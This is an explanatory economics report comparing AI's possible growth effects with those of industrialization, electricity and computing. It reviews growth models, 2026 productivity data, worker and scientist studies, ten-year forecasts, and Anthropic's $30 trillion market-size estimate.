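Computing's contribution to annual labor productivity growth rose to 0.87 percentage points in 1991–95 and to 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Overall labor productivity growth rose from 1.54% to 2.43% a year between the same two periods, so computing can account for all of the acceleration. The computing figures cover both computers and telecommunications, and the internet was responsible for only part of them.

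The surge was over by about 2004. From then until the pandemic, US labor productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year, close to the rate of the 1970s and 1980s, even though smartphones were giving nearly everyone mobile internet access. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a productivity slowdown across most industrialized nations over several decades. Robert Gordon, whom Kishtainy cites, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of easy inventions as important as electric light and running water.

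Falling prices also make it hard to measure how much of the economy computing reorganized. Information technology has accounted for about 3% to 4.5% of the value produced in the American economy since 1985, according to Jones's figures, although few offices or shops could now run without it. Computing power became so cheap that buying far more of it hardly raised its share of spending. If the same happens with AI, its share of national income will be a poor guide to how many jobs and workplaces it has changed.

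### What AI would have to do to surpass them

| Precedent | Years to a large effect | Effect on growth | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialization (Britain) | About 80 from Watt's engine | Growth in output per worker rose from almost zero to nearly 1.2% a year, and growth continued | Eventually the whole economy |
| Electricity (US) | About 40 from the first power stations | Growth in factory productivity rose from under 1% to over 5% a year for a decade | Nearly every branch of manufacturing, other sectors less |
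| Computing and the internet (US) | About 25 from the first microprocessors | Up to 1.79 points of yearly productivity growth, then a fade | Offices and shops above all |

The computing boom is probably the easiest to surpass. To do so, AI would have to add about 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for more than a decade. To surpass electricity, it would have to bring a productivity surge like that of the 1920s to hospitals, building sites and offices as well as factories. Comparisons of speed depend on the start date. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI has until about 2047 to keep pace with computing and until about 2062 to keep pace with electricity.

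In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones reviews 150 years of inventions, from electric lighting to the internet, and concludes that apparently none of them changed the American economy's long-run growth rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%, and a reader looking for a jump in the growth rate would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

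Industrialization is a much harder test because it permanently raised the growth rate. In leading countries it eventually added about 2 percentage points to yearly growth in income per person. For AI to add more than that, growth would have to rise above 4% and stay there. But industrialization also multiplied the old rate by about twenty, and the same multiple today would mean growth of 40% a year. Amodei's figure of 10% to 20% falls between these two thresholds for "more profoundly".

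An economy growing at a rate g per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2%. Over the same 35 years, it would become 28 times as large at 10% growth and about 590 times as large at 20%.

### How AI could break the pattern

The history of electricity and computing gives no reason to expect 10% growth. The argument for expecting it is that AI may automate invention, which would make AI more like the Industrial Revolution's new method of invention than like a better source of power.

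Growth economists describe invention with an equation. In the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, it is

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^ϕ

where Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is the resources that go into research, and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and ϕ to −2, so ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Each time the stock doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. As long as research depends on people, their numbers limit how fast R can grow. If computers can do the research, R can grow as fast as the supply of computers, and the new ideas help to make more and better computers.

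Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research, measured by a number called r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes returns of this kind as the number of times the efficiency of AI doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort doubles efficiency one and a half times, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency, and progress slows.

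*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and they describe only progress in AI. The economy could still grow at an ordinary rate if firms and hospitals could not use the results.

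Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to the rest of the economy. They add a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and let progress in one field of research help the others. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, yet growth becomes infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. A real economy would hit some limit first, so the result is best read as showing that growth would accelerate very sharply under the model's assumptions.

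Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would also raise growth dramatically, even without automating research, while automating research alone might not be enough. Today, extra machines add less and less output because there are too few people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, output would depend only on the stock of machines. Growth would then equal the share of output invested, times annual output per dollar of capital, minus wear and tear. If 20% of output is invested, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and wear and tear is 5%, growth is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If the machines became three times as productive, growth would be 19% a year.

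### How the slowest tasks could hold it back

These arguments assume that AI can do everything, or at least everything that matters. The standard reply is that most production needs many different tasks, and the ones machines can't do, which Jones calls weak links, will limit output. His best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though thousands of more sophisticated parts were working.

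Jones and Tonetti build this into their model with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. Take an economy with two tasks and a σ of one-half. In the simplest case its output Y obeys

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks that people and machines complete. If both are 2, output is 1. Doubling Y₁ raises output to only 1.33, and making Y₁ infinite raises it to 2. After that, all further growth has to come from the other task.

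In the general case, if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's costs that went to those tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at one-half, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also try a much larger change, in which AI takes over cognitive work worth a third of the economy. Their preferred σ is 0.3, and at that value the formula gives a factor of about 1.19, or a gain of 19% (they print 1.18).

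The 19% gain, which they find small, is small next to the forecasts of explosive growth but not next to the effects of earlier technologies. Spread over twenty years, it comes to almost 0.9 points a year, more than twice steam's peak contribution in Britain and about half of computing's in its best years. With σ at one-half, the gain would be 50%, or 2 points a year, which is more than computing added during its boom and would last longer. One can accept the weak-links model and still expect AI to surpass the internet, provided that AI takes over all cognitive work within twenty years, which is a large assumption. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

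Surpassing industrialization would be harder, because in the model lasting fast growth depends on the last few tasks. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks, but people always have to do the other 5%, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. With σ at 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, and the economy would be growing more slowly than it does now.

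Weak links can also hold back research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgment, computing power and data among the possible bottlenecks inside an AI company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the final bottleneck will be checking the work, so even if AI did 99% of it, the 1% that needs human oversight would set the pace. Much of the economy is also physical. Kishtainy mentions that the economy was far from meeting most of the economist William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity.

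### How quickly the bottlenecks could disappear

Economists and AI optimists agree that bottlenecks matter. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of their disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks as a limit on growth. Davidson and colleagues account for bottlenecks and find that they do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do everything, but they expect that to take decades.

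Their evidence for slowness is an estimate that, if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. By this estimate, faster machines did little for productivity until they took over new tasks. The estimate is fragile because they relied on ChatGPT to measure which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and because the loss falls to 57% with a lower σ. But it fits the history of electricity, where factory owners gained little by attaching a better motor to the old shafts.

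Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project growth in two cases. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this fast case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are preliminary, and in the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

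The gap between the two runs depends on Φ, the model's measure of how strongly ideas and automation feed each other. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The slow run has a Φ of 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 19%, though it gets there extremely slowly. With a Φ of 0.90 it would settle at 9%. When Φ is above 1, as in the fast run, where it is about 2, growth never settles. Economists can't yet measure Φ precisely enough to rule out either a modest acceleration or an explosion.

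Forecasts for the next ten years differ almost as widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. The annual figure is less than stationary steam engines contributed in Britain in the 1850s and 1860s. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply to Acemoglu, questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about what computing contributed between 1974 and 1990. Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate to ten years and was skeptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research, so his estimate is of little help in judging the argument from automated invention.

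The fast run will be easier to check than the slow one. Income per person grows by more than 4% a year from the start, so national statistics should show that growth within a few years if the run is right. In the slow run, it takes about 75 years before a future where machines eventually do everything looks different from one where some work always needs people.

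## What AI has done to the economy so far

American productivity has grown faster since early 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022. Economists can't yet say how much AI contributed, and the improvement is still smaller than the one that came with computers and the internet in the late 1990s.

### The latest growth figures

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official figures in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what a quarter's change would come to if it continued for a year, so productivity rose about 0.9% over the three months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected an annual rate of 2.8%, and that the previous quarter's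 rate was 2.1%.

Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, and statisticians revise them as better data come in. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6%. It also rose 2.1% in 2025 as a whole, according to early official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Factory productivity grew at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the strong third quarter.

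In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculated that productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, which began in late 2007, but the same as the average since 1947. Productivity growth seems to have returned to its usual rate after a slow period, and nothing in these figures is unusual enough to suggest an effect from AI.

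Growth in total output looks even more ordinary. *SF FedViews*, an economic outlook from the San Francisco branch of the US central bank, reports that gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over four quarters (Li, 2026). The bank estimates the normal trend at 2%. Growth is far below Amodei's 10% to 20% a year, and also below the growth of more than 4% in income per person with which Jones and Tonetti's fast projection begins.

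### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone gets any use out of it, because the construction and equipment for a data center count as investment even if it then sits idle. The comparison with electricity depends on how much more other businesses later produce by using the data center.

The Canadian bank BMO reports that six large American operators of cloud data centers plan more than $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, which is about 2.5% of a US economy of some $32 trillion. This spending adds less than 2.5 percentage points to growth because only an increase from the previous year counts, some of the money goes to sites abroad, and GDP leaves out imports, which include many of the chips and servers. If spending rose by $400 billion in a year and three-quarters of the increase paid for imported equipment, American producers would supply the other $100 billion,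 adding about 0.3 points to growth.

Manufacturing data are consistent with a boom that relies heavily on imports. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?*, nearly all the new American manufacturing capacity is in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. Where AI construction has put the most pressure on domestic suppliers, it has mainly raised prices and imports.

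Construction also affects productivity, because new equipment lets the same number of people produce more, which economists call capital deepening. According to San Francisco Fed figures reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), business output per hour grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022 but below the 3.3% of 1996 to 2004. More capital, together with heavier use of workers and equipment, accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5, nearly twice as much as between 2005 and 2022.

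These two causes therefore contributed roughly 0.7 points before 2023 and explain about 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. The other 0.4 points come from everything else, chiefly total factor productivity. If AI had caused the entire acceleration, which is very unlikely, it would already be adding more than steam did at its peak in Britain, but only a little over half of what computing added in its best years.

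Growth accounting does not neatly separate the building of data centers from the use of AI. A data center adds to capital whether or not it is used, but an empty one adds nothing to output, so it lowers total factor productivity. Total factor productivity would therefore be weak whether companies were building well ahead of demand or building data centers nobody will need.

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster tried to judge whether the acceleration will last. Their statistical model sorts past decades into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which the country is in now. It gives a 57% probability of a high-growth period using labor productivity through 2025, but only 21% using total factor productivity.

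Abdelrahman and Foerster then reran the model with data that stopped in 1997, when the computer boom had begun but economists could not yet be sure of it. The results looked much like today's. Both probabilities were rising, and labor productivity gave the more hopeful signal. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism, though a modest one, because they have only one boom to compare with and early signs like these may sometimes not be followed by a boom.

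Part of the improvement may not be real. *Q1 2026*, a commentary on the website of Britain's Productivity Institute, also puts trend growth at 2.5%, compared with less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. But it says immigration may have affected the data. If official surveys missed some of the hours recent immigrants worked but counted what they produced, productivity would look higher than it is.

### Industries and firms

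If AI caused the acceleration, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most, and to some extent it has. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But this sector also sells software and computing services to other companies, so its output rises when they buy AI, whether or not they benefit from it.

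The Kansas City Fed (2026) compared industries from late 2023 to mid-2025 and found that those with AI adoption rates ten percentage points higher had productivity growth about two percentage points a year higher. Adoption accounted for only 19% of the variation in growth between industries, and less than 3% of the variation in how each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. The bank concluded that adoption explained only a small share of the national improvement. AI may not have caused even that share, because industries that adopted it early may have been improving quickly for other reasons.

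The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found from transcripts of earnings calls that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. They have an obvious incentive to do so while investors are paying high prices for anything related to AI. Executives were much less positive in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but roughly nine in ten reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

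The survey doesn't rule out a small effect, because an executive would hardly notice a productivity gain of 1%. It appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover what firms have since done with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

### Jobs and workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared employment by age group in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to the least exposed.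 Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall.

The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, but it cannot rule out causes that affected young programmers in particular. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The study also doesn't measure output, so it can't show whether the firms that hired fewer beginners produced any more per hour.

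*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations where they should be useful. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived. The effect was close to zero in every occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

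This is probably the best evidence that a technology can spread quickly without changing much at first. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text, so they provide little evidence about systems that can do a day's programming alone. Danish pay agreements may also keep wages from changing quickly, and a firm might gain a good deal from AI without raising its workers' pay.

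Workers' own reports of saved time also need some care, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In 2025 the research group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and used models that are now well out of date. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI did speed programmers up, but many avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, so METR considered the result unreliable.

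### Scientists

The argument for explosive growth depends on AI speeding up research, so AI's effect on scientists matters more than their small numbers suggest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 scientists with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which would be about 17% of a 40-hour week, far above the 3% in Denmark. They put most of the saved time back into research.

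The seven-hour figure may be too high. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Codreanu told Hall that, of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI's output and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five.

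The findings on bottlenecks are more important than those on hours. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Because testing is the bottleneck, a laboratory gains from extra ideas only if AI also helps it choose better ones to test.

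Automated laboratories, Anthropic's answer to slow experiments, do not yet remove this bottleneck. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The cures Anthropic promises for cancer and Alzheimer's disease depend on work with animals.

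OpenAI and Anthropic published their own studies within a day of each other in November. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Usage records don't rely on people's memory, but they don't show whether the work led to a discovery. In the OpenAI study, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they had all signed up to use it.

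### Forecasts for the next ten years

Most forecasts of AI's effect on output multiply the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves there. Acemoglu's low estimate, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is the easiest to follow. He assumed that AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that. Where firms did use it, it would save 27% of labor costs, and labor was a little over half of all costs. The gain in total factor productivity over the decade is then

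0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66%.

The method is sound for small changes, but its inputs are out of date. Acemoglu took the 23% share from a study of computer vision, not language models, and the 27% saving from two experiments with the writing and customer-service tools of the early 2020s. If half of the exposed work were worth handing to AI and the saving were 50%, the gain would be 2.7% over the decade, or just under 0.3 points a year. If all of it were worth handing over and the saving were 80%, the gain would be 8.5%, or about 0.8 points a year. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, where optimists expect most of the gain.

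Most private-sector economists' estimates are near the lower end. According to BMO, most of them expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over the next decade. This is BMO's summary of mainstream opinion, so it doesn't show how many economists expect a much larger effect.

Anthropic published a much higher estimate in November 2025, based on 100,000 conversations with Claude. The company had Claude judge how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and concluded that AI cut the time by about 80%. It then weighted the savings by each kind of task's share of the economy's wages. It estimated that adopting the models of that time across the whole economy within ten years would raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points.

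The estimate's weakness is that Claude judged its own usefulness from the text of a conversation, which doesn't show the time a user later spent checking or discarding the answer. In January 2026 Anthropic accounted for tasks Claude fails at, which cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. Users also bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and it would presumably save less time on others.

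| Forecast | Addition to yearly productivity growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Under 0.07 points (total factor productivity) | AI affects about 5% of work in ten years and saves 27% of labor costs there |
| Private-sector economists, from BMO | 0.1 to 0.3 points | Generative AI only, over ten years |
| Executives, from Yotzov and colleagues | About 0.5 points | What managers expect at their own firms over three years |
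| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 points | As below, but allowing for failed tasks |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 points | The whole economy adopts existing models in ten years |

Even Anthropic's first estimate only equals what computing added between 1996 and 2001, though the gain would last about twice as long. That is far less than the comparison with industrialization implies. To support that comparison, the company has to rely on models much better than those of 2025 and on AI that speeds up research, both of which its estimate deliberately leaves out.

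### Why the measured effects may lag behind the technology

A model can improve greatly in a year without more people using it or using it for more of their work. Suppose that half of all workers use AI and that it saves them 5% of their time. That frees 2.5% of all working hours. If employers turn half of those hours into extra output, output gets a one-time increase of 1.25%. To add a percentage point to growth every year, AI would have to free about another 2% of working hours each year.

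If slow adoption is the explanation, productivity should rise as firms use AI for more hours of work, and it should grow faster at heavy users than at similar firms that started late. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI can't test this, because they count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its accounting to AI. Statisticians would need to record the share of work done with AI and follow the same firms for several years.

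Firms may also need to reorganize before they benefit much from AI, as factory owners did with electric motors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have described how this can make productivity look worse at first. A company that spends a year redesigning its work and retraining its staff pays for many hours that produce nothing it can sell, and national accounts mostly don't record the new way of working as an investment. Measured productivity dips, then rises as the redesign starts to increase output. If AI follows this pattern, gains should grow with the number of years since a firm adopted it, and should be largest at firms that changed their processes rather than just buying subscriptions.

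Some benefits don't enter GDP. If a free chatbot's sound answer saves someone a $300 lawyer's bill, that person is better off, but measured output may fall. A more accurate diagnosis at the same price may also add nothing to GDP. Evidence of better quality would have to come from other records, such as hospital survival rates or the time and money it takes to get a drug approved. Anyone whose forecast has failed can cite unmeasured quality as the reason, so that explanation is credible only where such records improve.

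Falling prices also make AI's contribution to output hard to measure. If the price of an AI service falls by 90% and customers use ten times as much of it, they spend the same as before. Statisticians will record a tenfold rise in output if their price index captures the whole fall, but no rise if it misses the fall entirely. AI can also hold down prices in the industries that use it. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices rose less than elsewhere in industries with unusually strong productivity growth. Translation, bookkeeping and routine legal work should therefore become cheaper relative to services such as plumbing. If they don't, either AI is saving little in those industries or firms are keeping the savings as profit, which would show in their accounts.

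The end of the data center construction boom will be a useful test of the national figures, because capital deepening will slow when spending levels off. If AI is doing what computers did in the 1990s, total factor productivity should pick up by then and keep labor productivity growing at 2.5% or more. There would be strong evidence against Anthropic's claim if AI handled a large share of office work for several years, total factor productivity still grew no faster than in the 2010s, and neither prices nor the records of hospitals and laboratories showed any improvement. A return to labor productivity growth of 1.5% while most firms still used AI for an hour or two a week would be much weaker evidence.

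## Turning the vision into a market estimate of $30 trillion

Investors can use a market size in dollars to value a company, but not a phrase like "more profoundly than electricity". On August 25, 2026, Corrie Driebusch of The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured the whole market it says it could serve. Driebusch cited people familiar with the matter, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that such a large number would help to justify both Anthropic's valuation and its heavy spending on infrastructure.

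The estimate seems to have grown to $40 trillion by the autumn. Two days after Anthropic published its Form S-1, Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) linked that figure to the economic value of what knowledge workers produce. The figure more likely comes from the public filing than from the investor presentation, because Anthropic did not set a price range and start selling the shares to investors until November 10. It is compatible with the August estimate, which was for more than $30 trillion. If $40 trillion is the right starting point, anything calculated from the August figure rises by a third.

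### Counting work instead of software

Anthropic based its $30 trillion estimate on all the work that AI models could complete, according to the Journal's sources. A software company would normally start with what customers spend on software. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who puts that spending at almost $1.5 trillion a year for businesses outside China. Anthropic's estimate is about 20 times as large.

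As of mid-September, Anthropic had not explained the calculation, according to Lu Yuan (2026) in *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (roughly, "Silicon Valley watch: Anthropic's $30 trillion narrative"). The total can still be compared with world pay. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, and workers receive a little over half of that, so $30 trillion is nearly half of the world's pay and $40 trillion is close to two-thirds. Knowledge workers are a minority, but they are well paid, so $30 trillion is high but possible. $40 trillion is harder to believe as a total of wages. It makes more sense if Anthropic counted what the work is worth to employers, who expect to earn more from an employee than they pay.

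Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Backed VC, made the case for this method in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026). Older business software made employees more productive but rarely replaced them. Claude can write a program from start to finish, so Brunicki thinks one could argue that its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

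Some customers already use Claude this way. Lu met an entrepreneur from San Jose who two years ago ran a team of 20 and now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A startup called NeoCognition told Lu that it pays about $600,000 a month to use Claude. That amount is more typical of a startup's payroll than of its software budget.

Most users are far below this. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports from the public filing that people on Anthropic's plan for large companies who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month each, an ordinary price for office software. The top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. Lu explains that code is easy to check, so a company can work out what the saved hours were worth. A finance director can't price an improvement in the marketing department's creativity this way.

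Optimists see the low spending elsewhere as room to grow. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but according to Fried, these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses in the third quarter, so they could afford to pay much more. Whether they do depends on Claude becoming as useful to their lawyers and accountants as it is to their programmers.

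### How large $30 trillion is

Nolan writes that the estimate is larger than China's economy, about the size of America's, and a quarter of the world's. The Journal compared it with last year's revenue of 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Anthropic's figure is more than twelve times their total of $2.4 trillion. The 191 probably don't include Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which S&P assigns to other sectors. Adding their revenue of roughly $1.3 trillion would lower the multiple to about eight.

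Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, called the estimate absurd, comparing it with American GDP, which he put at $32.5 trillion. He accused Wall Street and Silicon Valley of using such claims to take money from unwitting investors before the bubble collapses. Hickey may be right about the bubble, but Anthropic was counting work around the world, so it makes more sense to compare the estimate with the world economy. It comes to about a quarter of world output, which is not an absurd value for work that people do at a desk.

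The main problem with the $30 trillion estimate is that a total addressable market is supposed to measure potential revenue. An employer who pays $100,000 for a piece of work has little reason to switch to an AI system at the same price unless it is faster or better. AI companies win work mainly by charging less. If AI did all $30 trillion worth of work at a tenth of the price, a company with every customer would take in $3 trillion.

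Customers might buy more work once it is cheap. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price drops to a fraction p of its old level, total spending becomes

$30 trillion × p^(1 − ε)

With p at 0.1 and ε at zero, spending is $3 trillion. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for how easily one task replaces another. That value is a rough guide to ε for knowledge work as a whole, and it gives spending of about $6 trillion. Spending stays at $30 trillion only if ε is 1, meaning customers buy ten times as much work at a tenth of the price.

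Demand for code may be that elastic. Armstrong reports that after Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model in November 2025, its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%. He sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource when it gets cheaper to use. But Anthropic had also just released a better Opus, so the price cut can't explain all of the increase. Programming may also be a special case, because most companies want much more software than they have, while few would want many more tax returns.

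### What became of Uber's, WeWork's and SpaceX's estimates

Companies about to sell shares have made similar estimates before. Uber told investors in 2019 that its market was worth $6 trillion, a figure it calculated by valuing every mile that people travel by private car and public transport. The estimate was a poor guide to Uber's revenue, which was about $44 billion in 2024, less than 1% of that figure. Uber's shares fell below their offering price on the first day, but by 2025 they were trading at about twice that price.

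WeWork, which leased office buildings and rented out the desks, claimed a market of $3 trillion the same year. It had to abandon its share offering when investors examined its losses and management more closely. It reached the stock market in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy two years later. WeWork had signed long leases while many of its customers could leave at short notice, and a larger market would not have fixed that.

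The previous record was held by SpaceX, which gave investors a market estimate of $28.5 trillion and went public in June 2026 at a value of close to $2 trillion. In August, Dina observed that the estimate had not held up the share price. By October, however, Parekh put SpaceX's value at around $2 trillion again, and the company had just reported its first profit since listing, thanks to its AI business. A few months of trading are too short to test such a large estimate.

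Much of the SpaceX estimate was about AI. Bankers put the market for xAI, SpaceX's main AI business, at $22 trillion, according to *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his valuations of technology companies. He found that figure "more hallucination than estimate". The xAI estimate also overlaps with Anthropic's. If both companies are counting the same office work, they can't both be paid for it, so an investor who holds shares in each would overstate the total market by adding the two estimates together.

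### From the value of work to one company's revenue

Getting from the value of work to a company's sales takes three more numbers: the share of the work that AI does, the price of AI as a fraction of the wages it replaces, and the company's share of AI sales. Suppose that AI does 20% of the work, charges 10% of the wage cost, and one company makes 30% of the sales. Its yearly revenue is then

$30 trillion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = $180 billion

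These are round numbers for illustration, and modest changes to them matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Starting value | Revenue with a lower value | Revenue with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI does | 20% | $45 billion at 5% | $450 billion at 50% |
| Price of AI compared with wages | 10% | $54 billion at 3% | $540 billion at 30% |
| One company's share of AI sales | 30% | $60 billion at 10% | $360 billion at 60% |
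| All three changed together | | $4.5 billion | $2.7 trillion |

The highest result is 600 times the lowest, although all of them start from the same $30 trillion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the lowest result is already too low. The highest would exceed the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies.

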